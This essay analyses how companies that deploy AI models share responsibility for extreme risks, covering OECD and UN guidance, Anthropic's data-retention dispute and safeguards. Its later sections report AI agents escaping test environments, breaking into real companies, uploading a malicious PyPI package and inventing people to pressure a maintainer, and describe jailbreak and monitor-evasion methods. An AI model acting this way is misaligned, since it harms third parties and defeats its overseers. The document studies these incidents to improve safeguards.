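A company's responsibility can also grow if it does nothing about a harm. In another of the OECD's examples, a developer buys training data from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic images. The developer is at first only linked to that harm, but if it keeps buying and takes no steps to reduce the harm, it may over time be contributing to it. The same could happen to a host that keeps serving a suspicious account, or a fund that keeps approving a developer's plans after hearing of failed safety tests.

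### What the UN and the OECD ask of AI companies

The OECD published its AI guidance on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do. The first group supplies inputs and includes venture funds, other providers of capital and cloud companies. The second designs, builds, adapts, deploys or operates AI systems, and the third uses them in its own products and operations.

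The biotechnology firm fits two of these groups. It uses someone else's model in a product, and it also operates the resulting system for customers, which the OECD counts as part of the middle group's work. The OECD suggests that companies in that group set criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigate those sales before approving them. Its examples of high-risk uses include those that pose biological risks.

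When their own checks mark a developer as high-risk, investors, hosts and ordinary users should instead ask it what serious risks it has found, how it ranked them, what it is doing about them and how it measures the results. If the developer will not answer, they can turn to academic studies or independent safety ratings while they keep asking. A venture fund with a board seat could do this promptly. An index fund holding thousands of companies could not question all of them, but the OECD allows companies with very many business relationships to start where the danger is greatest.

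The guidance is voluntary, but governments have committed to promoting the guidelines it is based on. Anyone can bring a complaint under those guidelines to a national contact point, a government-backed office that offers mediation and must publish a final statement. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, criticizes the guidance for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The OECD says it left the list open so that the guidance would not go out of date. For extreme risks the criticism is partly justified, because the worked examples concern privacy, union-busting and distressed workers, and a company would have to work out for itself how they apply to a pandemic.

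The UN human rights office's B-Tech project published three papers in 2023 that apply the Guiding Principles to generative AI (UN B-Tech Project, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, 2023). According to GoodCorporation's *AI and human rights due dilligence* (2026), the office and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a separate body of experts, each reported in 2025 on companies that buy and deploy AI. The Working Group says that a company cannot outsource its responsibility to respect human rights. It also suggests that customers of the same developer combine their leverage, since one buyer may be too small to make the developer change anything. This suggestion is close to Young's view that people have to meet a shared responsibility together.

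The Working Group says much less to investors. In a single sentence, it recommends that they align their AI investments with human rights standards and look for actual and potential harms, but it does not explain what they should do after finding one. More detail may come from a partnership on responsible AI investment between B-Tech and the Project Liberty Institute, whose related work has involved more than 60 institutions that invest in funds. The Working Group's report is also mostly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, rather than frontier models.

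### When the harm is unlikely, unprecedented and irreversible

Companies routinely ignore very small chances. Parfit thought this was reasonable in ordinary life, but a mistake when an act could affect a huge number of people or when many people take the same small chance. Suppose the biotechnology firm has 500 customers, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a million deaths. No single customer seems worth worrying about, but together they create a chance of about one in 2,000 each year that a million people die, or an average of 500 deaths a year.

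The OECD's method ranks harms by likelihood and severity, which covers how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A company facing one risk that is likely but mild and another that is unlikely but severe should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever is more significant at the time.

Estimating likelihood is harder when the harm has never happened. The OECD's examples of evidence are repeated reports of misuse and complaints from a fifth of a chatbot's users. Nobody has such a record for an AI-assisted pandemic. My invented figure of one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, which would change the case for an expensive precaution. Without a record, it is harder to claim that a company knew what would happen, but the company has a stronger duty to investigate because it cannot wait for complaints to find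 out about the risk.

The OECD's guidance on due diligence works less well for irreversible harms. The OECD expects companies to keep improving, not to be perfect or resolve every risk at once. That is sensible for a biased hiring tool, which a company can correct after the first complaints, but much less reassuring if the first failure could kill a million people. The OECD also expects anyone who causes or contributes to a harm to provide remedy, which could do little for the people killed.

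Still, extreme stakes do not justify every precaution. Delaying a useful medicine can also cause deaths, which are just as irreversible. The OECD advises companies to consider weighing a precaution against the other risks it might create and the benefits of using the system. For the biotechnology firm, that favours having a biologist check a suspicious order before it goes out, rather than shutting several hundred laboratories out of the program.

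## What do deployers see, and what reason do they have to act?

A biologist can check a suspicious order only if somebody has noticed it is suspicious. In the hypothetical case, the biotechnology firm, the cloud host and the developer each see a different part of what a customer does, and nobody sees all of it.

### One request, three views

Suppose a researcher asks the planning program how to grow a certain virus. The firm knows her name, her employer and the project she says she is working on. It also knows which laboratory files and ordering systems the program can reach, and it can find out later whether an order arrived or anyone complained. But without a biologist on staff, it can't judge whether the answer was dangerous.

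The host knows which firm's account sent the request, how much computing power the request used and who pays the bill, but it has no particular need to know that the researcher exists.

The developer may see the text of her question without knowing who wrote it, but it may also see everyone else's questions. If accounts at forty software firms start asking for parts of the same procedure in the same week, each firm sees one odd question, while the developer could see all forty.

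How much text reaches the developer depends partly on how the customer bought the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Customers who wanted either model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, had to choose a setting that shares data with the model's provider. Under any other setting, according to AWS, Bedrock listed the models as unavailable and blocked requests to them.

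The developer also knows how its models behaved in testing, and customers may find out late or never. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that on 30 July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company's October filing to sell shares described four models that had got out of their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and obtained someone's personal data. Any hospital that connected Claude to its records before 30 July did so without Anthropic's report.

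Anthropic concedes in the same filing, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after customers are using it. The first evidence of a new danger could therefore turn up in a deployer's records, where the developer might never see it.

### What one deployer could have noticed

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is a good test of what a deployer can see. Anthropic reported in November that the attackers had split their intrusions into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and had told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, so no deployer stood between them and the developer.

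If the attackers had instead spread their 30 or so targets across the products of ten software firms, each firm would have seen a customer probing the networks of three companies, as honest security consultants do. The firm might have noticed that the account worked faster than any human team could. Better still, it could have asked the customer to prove that the three companies had agreed to the tests. A deployer can call the companies to check, whereas a developer reading the same text can rely only on what the attacker says.

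So a careful firm might well have stopped its own share of the campaign. But it could not have known about the other 27 targets, and the attackers could have moved their work to a less careful firm.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes another attack that is hard to spot when each deployer sees only part of it. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends a model hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A deployer that receives 600 versions through one account has a good chance of spotting them, but if they are split evenly among 20 deployers, each receives only 30, and a puzzled customer might rephrase a question that many times in a week.

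Deployers are better placed than developers to detect an attacker who is impersonating a member of the deployer's staff. Some of the misuse that Anthropic saw in 2026 involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief using a bank employee's password looks like that employee to the developer, but the bank can check whether the employee was on holiday at the time.

### Why business customers want less monitoring

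Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs. The developer's automated systems still check each request as it arrives, then discard it. If the developer later learns of a new method of attack, it can't search earlier requests for other people who used it.

Customers could get this term from Anthropic directly or when they bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They had decent reasons to want it. Many companies must notify all their own customers before they let another supplier hold data, and then rewrite their contracts. Others must follow rules about who may see confidential legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. JetStream's *AI Advisory* raised the same worry about medical records and client documents sitting on Anthropic's servers for a month. Each stored copy also increases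 the risk of theft.

The word "zero" in "zero data retention" can mislead buyers, however, because a company can promise to discard every prompt and still know how often a customer used the model and whether that use set off an alarm. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether the supplier keeps logs, safety signals and other data about their use, where it keeps them, and who holds the encryption keys.

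Privacy and safety conflict here. A bank that insists on zero retention protects its clients, but it also stops the developer from looking for patterns across many requests, which no bank can do itself. The loss is small if only a few customers do this, but if most large customers do, an attacker who gets hold of one of their accounts can expect the developer to have no record of his earlier steps when he takes the next one.

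### How customers changed Anthropic's policy

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its new models. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026), the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that sold the models. A few approved reviewers could read a conversation flagged for potential serious harm, and a log they could not alter would record each time they did. The company said it would not train its models on the data.

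The page carried praise from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. Many other customers objected. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, guessed that Anthropic would have to change course because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Customers who refused data retention could keep using older Claude models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic did not extend the requirement to the latest version of Opus, another of its models.

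According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted in a company report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero ...". It added that this posed a real risk to the business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same policy. They did not, and OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Anthropic therefore bore the commercial burden of a precaution that benefited everyone.

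OpenAI did not dispute Anthropic's reason for requiring data logs. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that risks often show up only over a series of exchanges. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to say that checking one request at a time was enough, so its agreement with Anthropic is more convincing.

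In September Anthropic announced its own compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and on 23 November it began releasing an early version. Someone still has to keep the data for 30 days, but the customer can now keep it in its own cloud account and hold the encryption keys. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software from time to time to scan the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. When the software finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversations.

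The table shows what each company can see under the three arrangements.

| Company | Anthropic's 30-day policy | Zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Automated checks on each request, and patterns across customers for 30 days | Automated checks on each request | Automated checks on each request, and alerts without the text |
| Deployer | Its users and whatever records it keeps | Its users and whatever records it keeps | Its users, 30 days of records and detailed alerts |
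| Host | Accounts and computing use; on Amazon and Google, it stores the data | Accounts and computing use | Accounts and computing use; it stores data that the customer has encrypted |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that, under this compromise, a company's own security team must now deal with the alerts. A large bank has such a team and already watches its staff for signs of fraud. The biotechnology firm might have only two people for this work, and they might also handle general IT support.

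The system can fail if the customer is malicious, because the detailed alert then goes to the culprit. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and it would still know that an alert had been triggered. A campaign spread across many customers looks harder to catch. Anthropic might receive ten alerts from ten firms, but it could not read the conversations to check whether the same people were behind them.

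The transition also leaves a gap, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications until the new system is ready for them. The biotechnology firm sells its program to outsiders, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer them the same terms.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic returned to the dispute on page 49 of its prospectus. He lists data retention among the reasons revenue grew by only 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He also blames customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of a new OpenAI model, so it is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the policy. Anthropic evidently thought the loss was large enough to justify building an alternative.

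### What a deployer stands to gain and lose

A deployer that adopts a new model early keeps most of the benefit, such as lower costs or customers won from slower rivals. But if the model contributes to a catastrophe, nearly all the harm falls on other people.

Suppose the biotechnology firm is worth $50 million, and that spending $200,000 a year on checking its customers would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 100,000. On average, the checks would save the world $1 million a year, five times what they cost. But the firm can't lose more than the $50 million it is worth, so the same reduction is worth only $500 a year to its owners, who would skip the checks if they thought only about money.

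The host has a similar problem. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). When a host closes an account, it loses those fees and any gain the account would have brought to its shares in Anthropic.

Ordinary failures are different, because the deployer suffers from them directly. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 American executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects many suppliers' products, so it benefits from this worry, and executives may not know how their staff would cope.

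In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until the restrictions were lifted. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams which had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. This was a fairly mild test of that planning, since the order covered only Anthropic's top models. Any company that scrambled now has a reason to arrange a backup, and if enough companies do so, the failure of one developer is less likely to bring down many institutions at once.

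Self-interest can also lead deployers to take precautions against misuse. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). A company that watches its accounts closely enough to avoid such a bill would probably notice a thief running thousands of requests overnight. The financial technology company FIS has gone further by testing Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems, which helps protect the payments that pass through them.

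But self-interest gives a deployer no reason to take precautions that protect only strangers. The biotechnology firm loses money if it turns away a paying laboratory that is vague about its research. If it reports a dangerous answer to the developer, it may lose access to a feature that its other customers like. It will not have to pay for the harm it fails to prevent elsewhere.

### Who has bargaining power?

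Deployers who want more safety than the developer offers can ask for it before they buy, but most have little leverage alone. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that rate, losing a customer who spends $100,000 a year would reduce its revenue by about $3 in every $1 million.

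Anthropic's biggest customers could each still get a meeting with anyone at the company, but their power is shrinking as more customers arrive and existing ones spend more. ITPro reports that two customers accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue each in 2025, or roughly $550 million each. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five together accounted for about a quarter, and none for more than 10%. The Indian Express puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900.

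Smaller buyers can act together, as the UN Working Group recommends, and the dispute over data retention shows that this can work. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group through which the security chiefs of the largest American banks work together. Eight of its members specified what running the most capable models inside a major bank would require, including who would hold the data and when a person could look at it.

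These customers had impressive bargaining power, but they used it mainly to keep their data away from the developer. Many accepted the case for monitoring, and some wanted help monitoring their own AI systems. Stripe, which had praised the original policy in June, also praised its replacement, because the records would stay in Stripe's own cloud account. The banks could have asked just as firmly for the results of Anthropic's tests on biological weapons, or for a promise to tell them within a week of any escape from a test environment, but Anthropic's account of the talks mentions no such request.

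### What contracts can do

Some contracts assign a duty through a warranty, which is an enforceable promise that a fact is true. Anthropic's terms for American schools require the school to warrant that it has legal authority to let Claude process information about students, and to promise not to use Claude for that purpose without that authority. This is sensible because Anthropic cannot easily tell from a prompt what a school's lawyers have approved.

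The biotechnology firm could likewise require each laboratory to warrant that it has a licence for the organisms it studies. A false warranty would give the firm grounds to close the account, but a would-be murderer would sign one anyway, so the firm would also need to check some of the licences.

Usage terms can also let a developer act quickly. Under Anthropic's temporary offer of zero retention, its usage policy and automated checks still apply, and Anthropic "may modify or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse". A deployer that fails to deal with dangerous users could lose a term that its own clients depend on, which gives it a selfish reason to act. But the threat works only if Anthropic finds out about the misuse, which is harder when it keeps no records.

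An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses of another party, usually if an outsider sues. In late 2023, when many companies were afraid to use AI-written text, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims, which made adoption safer for those customers. An indemnity for catastrophic misuse could give a deployer less reason to check its users, because it would expect the developer to pay. If the deployer had to indemnify the developer instead, it would have more reason to check, but only up to the amount it could afford to pay.

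### Have buyers acted on extreme risks?

There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a commercial deployer changing supplier because a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Companies negotiate in private, so some may have asked hard questions, but their spending gives little sign of it. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% in the first weeks of the quarter in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Revenue might have risen faster without the break-in, and the figure includes consumers as well as companies, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

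Buyers do threaten to leave over price. The same article describes businesses choosing cheaper models to save money, including Chinese ones that anyone can download. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the food-recycling company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" for AI developers.

Advice to buyers has the same emphasis. CX Today's questions concern privacy. In ITPro, Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, suggests asking suppliers which other companies they depend on and how much notice they give before changing a model. The answers would help a company survive an outage but would not show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

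The US government has dropped a supplier on security grounds. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). This was a political order covering the whole government, so it is poor evidence of how an agency that was free to choose would respond to a worrying safety test.

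Amazon's conduct in June is the closest a business partner has come to acting on a dangerous capability. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Fable after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and Fortune describes it as the trigger for the government's action against Anthropic.

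Amazon's motives are hard to read. It owns a large stake in Anthropic and earns fees from selling Claude, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes its concern more believable, but it also builds competing models. It acted on something it had found by testing the model, and it went to the government rather than relying on its contract. The biotechnology firm could type the same rephrased question, but it would need someone who could recognise a dangerous answer.

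## Can deployers reduce an extreme risk, or make it worse?

Amazon's researchers could find a weakness in Fable, but only Anthropic could retrain the model. A deployer's choices about users, tools and output can still prevent some disasters that the developer cannot. Bad choices can create a danger that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

### Which safeguards each company controls

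The developer can reduce misuse by training the model to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check every customer's requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

The biotechnology firm in the hypothetical case has no such reach, but it can find out who its customers are. Before it opens an account, it could confirm that the laboratory exists, that the applicant works there and that it has a licence for the organisms it studies. It could let new customers search the literature straight away but let them plan experiments only after those checks. A second login step, such as a code on the employee's phone, would make a stolen password less useful.

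Some people who might misuse the program are working biologists who would pass every identity check. The firm would have to notice when a customer started asking about things outside his stated project, and the developer would have to judge whether the answers were dangerous. Neither can do the other's part, so they need an agreed way to reach each other quickly.

Loss of control calls for different precautions. The developer can change how the model behaves and test it before release, while the deployer decides which systems the model can access. If the planning program can draft an order but has no password for the ordering system, it can't place a bad order itself. The firm could also cap the value of orders, restrict them to a list of suppliers and have a biologist approve anything unusual.

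Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A biologist who sees 300 orders a day, of which perhaps one a year is dangerous, will soon approve them without reading. She would do better to review only the five strangest orders each day. She should also look at each order before reading the model's explanation, which could mislead her when she is tired. In a September 2026 analysis, Anthropic reported a similar error by monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. In a test, the software would have missed one real attack because the reasoning led it to classify the target as a simulation.

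To shut the model down, the firm should be able to cancel the model's password at the ordering system, which works even if the model ignores an instruction to stop. The model also needs a way to stop a task itself. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test after it was unable to abort its task.

If a widely used model fails, the developer can bring in spare computing power, but only the deployer can keep its own work going. The laboratories might save a weekly copy of their plans in an ordinary file. A hospital needs staff who still practise the manual procedure. A second AI supplier also helps, unless it rents from the same cloud host as the first or thousands of other companies switch to it at the same time. A hurried switch can also remove a safeguard if the firm built its checks around the first model and never tested them on the second.

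| Route to harm | What only the developer can do | What only the deployer can do | What needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Train the model to refuse; look for patterns across customers | Check a customer's identity and purpose | Connect a dangerous request to a person and stop them |
| Loss of control | Change the model's behaviour; test it before release | Limit tools and permissions; require approval | Investigate unexpected actions |
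| Failure of shared systems | Provide spare capacity; warn customers of changes | Keep a way to work without the model | Test new versions and rehearse an outage |

### When a company changes the model

A company can make a model more dangerous by adding to its capabilities or weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that it can do either deliberately or by accident. Suppose the biotechnology firm trains the model on its laboratory records so that it plans experiments better. The model may then unintentionally become better at planning dangerous experiments too. A criminal employee could cause this on purpose, or train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

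Improving a trained model can be cheap. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a model after its main training, such as giving it a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. For most of the techniques, achieving the same improvement through the original training would have taken more than five times as much computing power. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a model took $100 million of computing power to train, a customer might therefore spend under $1 million to match a model that would have cost the developer over $500 million. This holds only for the tasks the researchers measured, and a better score on a test of general skills is not the same as a better ability to make weapons.

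Weakening a model's safeguards can also be cheap. Researchers have undone the safety training of downloadable models at low cost while keeping most of the models' abilities. Others used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, and OpenAI's checks on the training data did not catch this.

The accidental version is more worrying for an honest deployer. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code. A firm that tested only the skill it had changed would miss the harmful advice.

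Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modification causing real-world harm. They suggest this may be because it is hard to prove that the modification, rather than the original model, caused the harm. The research shows that a deployer can make a model more dangerous, but gives little idea of how often this has happened.

The obvious precaution is to test the model again after every change, but neither company can easily do this alone. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, so no developer could anticipate every change. The biotechnology firm knows what it changed, but it has no biologist to write the dangerous test questions and probably shouldn't keep a list of them. The developer could test each modified model privately and tell the firm only whether it had become more dangerous.

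### Models that nobody can withdraw

A developer that serves its own model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Nobody could do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The developer could delete the file from its website, but existing copies would keep working. The developer also cannot close a dangerous user's account or fix a fault in copies that other people hold.

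A downloaded model may also lack some of the protection that customers of a served model get, because much of it comes from classifiers and monitoring that the developer runs alongside the model. A company that downloads a model has to supply these itself and update them as attackers find new methods. Williams and colleagues note, however, that a company with the weights may be better able to find and fix a danger that its own changes introduced. A large bank could perhaps do this, but a village clinic could not.

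Checking customers is less effective when anyone can download the model, because an attacker turned away by the biotechnology firm can run the same model themselves. The checks still help protect whatever the firm has added, such as its laboratory records or its accounts with suppliers.

The firm could also publish its modified version, which is much more serious than using it. Anyone could then copy the improvements, and the firm could not recall them, just as the original developer cannot recall the original model. The firm should test for dangerous abilities before it publishes, while it can still withhold the model.

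The same permanence is useful in an outage. A hospital with its own copy of a modest open-weight model keeps that copy if its main supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders the supplier to stop.

### Companies with fewer restrictions

Some deployers have good reason to want weaker safeguards, because a company looking for flaws in its own software needs a model that will attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find and repair such flaws. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could also exploit the flaws it found. When the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 at the end of June, Anthropic restored access for a limited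 group of approved American organisations.

Developers call this arrangement trusted access. The customer proves who it is and what it needs the model for, and in return the developer relaxes some restrictions. A customer that uses the model through an account never holds the weights, so the developer can still cut off its access. The developer can also require monitoring, as when Amazon's cloud customers had to share data with Anthropic to use Mythos 5.

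A vetted organisation can still employ someone untrustworthy or have a password stolen. Suppose a developer approves 150 companies to use a model it considers too dangerous for the public, each company gives access to 20 employees, and a thief has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of getting into any one account. Thieves would then get into an average of three accounts a year. A company with this access should therefore give it to few people, confine the model to separate machines, and report unusual account activity to the developer the same day.

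The same bargain makes sense in biology, where a vaccine researcher may need to ask questions about a virus that an ordinary model refuses to answer. If a developer vetted the biotechnology firm and offered it a less restricted model for this purpose, the firm would have to decide which of its several hundred laboratories could use it. Opening the model to all of them would give access to hundreds of laboratories that nobody had vetted.

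Companies that test models for developers get the least restricted access. They may run unreleased models with the classifiers switched off, because developers want to know what the models can do without them. Several of these tests went wrong in 2026.

### How AI agents got out of their tests

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Developers and testers, not ordinary commercial deployers, ran the agents in the following incidents, and in most of the tests they instructed the agents to break into something.

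OpenAI built and ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. The models were running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). No contractor or customer shared control of the test environment, so preventing the break-in was up to OpenAI. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions.

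The largest group of incidents involved Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its tests included "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated company and retrieve hidden information. Irregular left the internet connection on by mistake. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real web domain.

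Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company with the matching name in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library used by programmers worldwide. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic later found the January incident with Opus 4.6, which happened in another test built by the same contractor.

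Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used passwords it found in a public repository in the other two. OpenAI and Meta also had incidents in Irregular's tests.

Irregular set up the environment and had the best chance of noticing the open connection. But Anthropic, which had told Claude it had no internet access, could have checked whether that was true. Anthropic concedes that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the test. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually had two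 or three days to complete a set of tests.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The badly chosen name explains why Opus 4.7 attacked one company, but it doesn't explain a package on PyPI.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access. It wanted them to work as a human attacker would, so it let them download tools and turned off the classifiers. The institute listed the systems they could attack but, according to OpenAI (2026), did not tell them how they could use the open internet. It counted 19 actions that went beyond the test. An OpenAI model took two of them, and among other things used a password-like token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

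Kumari reports that in the institute's tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack failed. A human approver at a bank should expect similar pressure if an agent can send messages.

| Test | Who set up the environment | Internet access | Who could have prevented the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
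| OpenAI's internal test | OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents got through | OpenAI |
| Irregular's tests for four developers | Irregular | Left on by mistake | Irregular, or the developer that hired it |
| AI Security Institute's test | The institute | Left on deliberately | The institute, with clearer limits and closer monitoring |

The models' behaviour mattered too. Anthropic said in July that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had partly changed its mind, having found that the models tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and took harmful actions to finish a task. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it kept attacking, though it stopped when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic still thinks that a closed connection would have prevented all four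 incidents. Both explanations can be true, since either a closed connection or a more cautious model would have been enough to prevent them.

### What an ordinary deployer can learn

A hospital that uses Claude to summarise records faces much less risk than Irregular did, because it does not tell the model to attack anything and it gets the safeguards that the testers turned off. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also calculates that the classifiers it runs with Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents, and that its separate safeguard for coding agents would have blocked two of them. These are a developer's estimates about its own products, but they suggest that the break-ins don't predict what hospitals will see.

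The mistakes were ordinary, and a hospital could easily make them. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but this did not close the connection. Similarly, if a hospital tells an agent not to open psychiatric records but the agent's account can still open them, the hospital is relying on the agent to obey. Removing the account's permission would protect the records even if the agent did not follow the instruction.

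Each company also relied on the other to have set up the test properly, which is the accountability sink that Saeri and colleagues describe. A deployer that hires a consultant to install an agent can just as easily create the same problem. SC Media suggests that testers record which version ran, its settings, who approved it and what changed. A deployer could ask its consultant for the same record, then have one of its own staff try to reach something the agent should not be able to.

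The testers had logs but had trouble finding the break-ins in them. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that its logs were full of attacks because attacks were the purpose of the exercise. Most deployers could detect such break-ins more easily. A bank's customer-service agent, for example, has no legitimate reason to scan 9,000 computers, so an alarm for that would rarely be false.

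Deployers would be unwise to count on a model to stop by itself. Google stresses that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as a real company. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when researchers reran it from various points in the incident, it continued the attack most of the time. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still far too often for a hospital to rely on them.

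The organisations that the agents broke into could also have protected themselves better. Apart from the Hugging Face case, the agents mostly used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

### Why incident reports matter

Most of these break-ins came to light because OpenAI published an embarrassing report about the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records, and by the following day it had found three incidents. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about another incident on 29 July. Irregular told Google at about the same time, more than two months after Gemini's break-ins. The first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

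Information sharing then slowed. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients. Google said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September. *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* (Asianet Newsable) reported that Google had told the affected companies and federal authorities, and that it argued the public did not need to know because the model had stopped and caused no harm.

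Other companies use reports to find the same fault in their own systems, and a harmless incident is as useful for this as a harmful one. Google instead argues as if a report were an admission of damage. Irregular had already fixed this fault by September, so the delay may have done little damage. But if someone had spotted and reported the open connection in January, the break-ins in April and May might not have happened.

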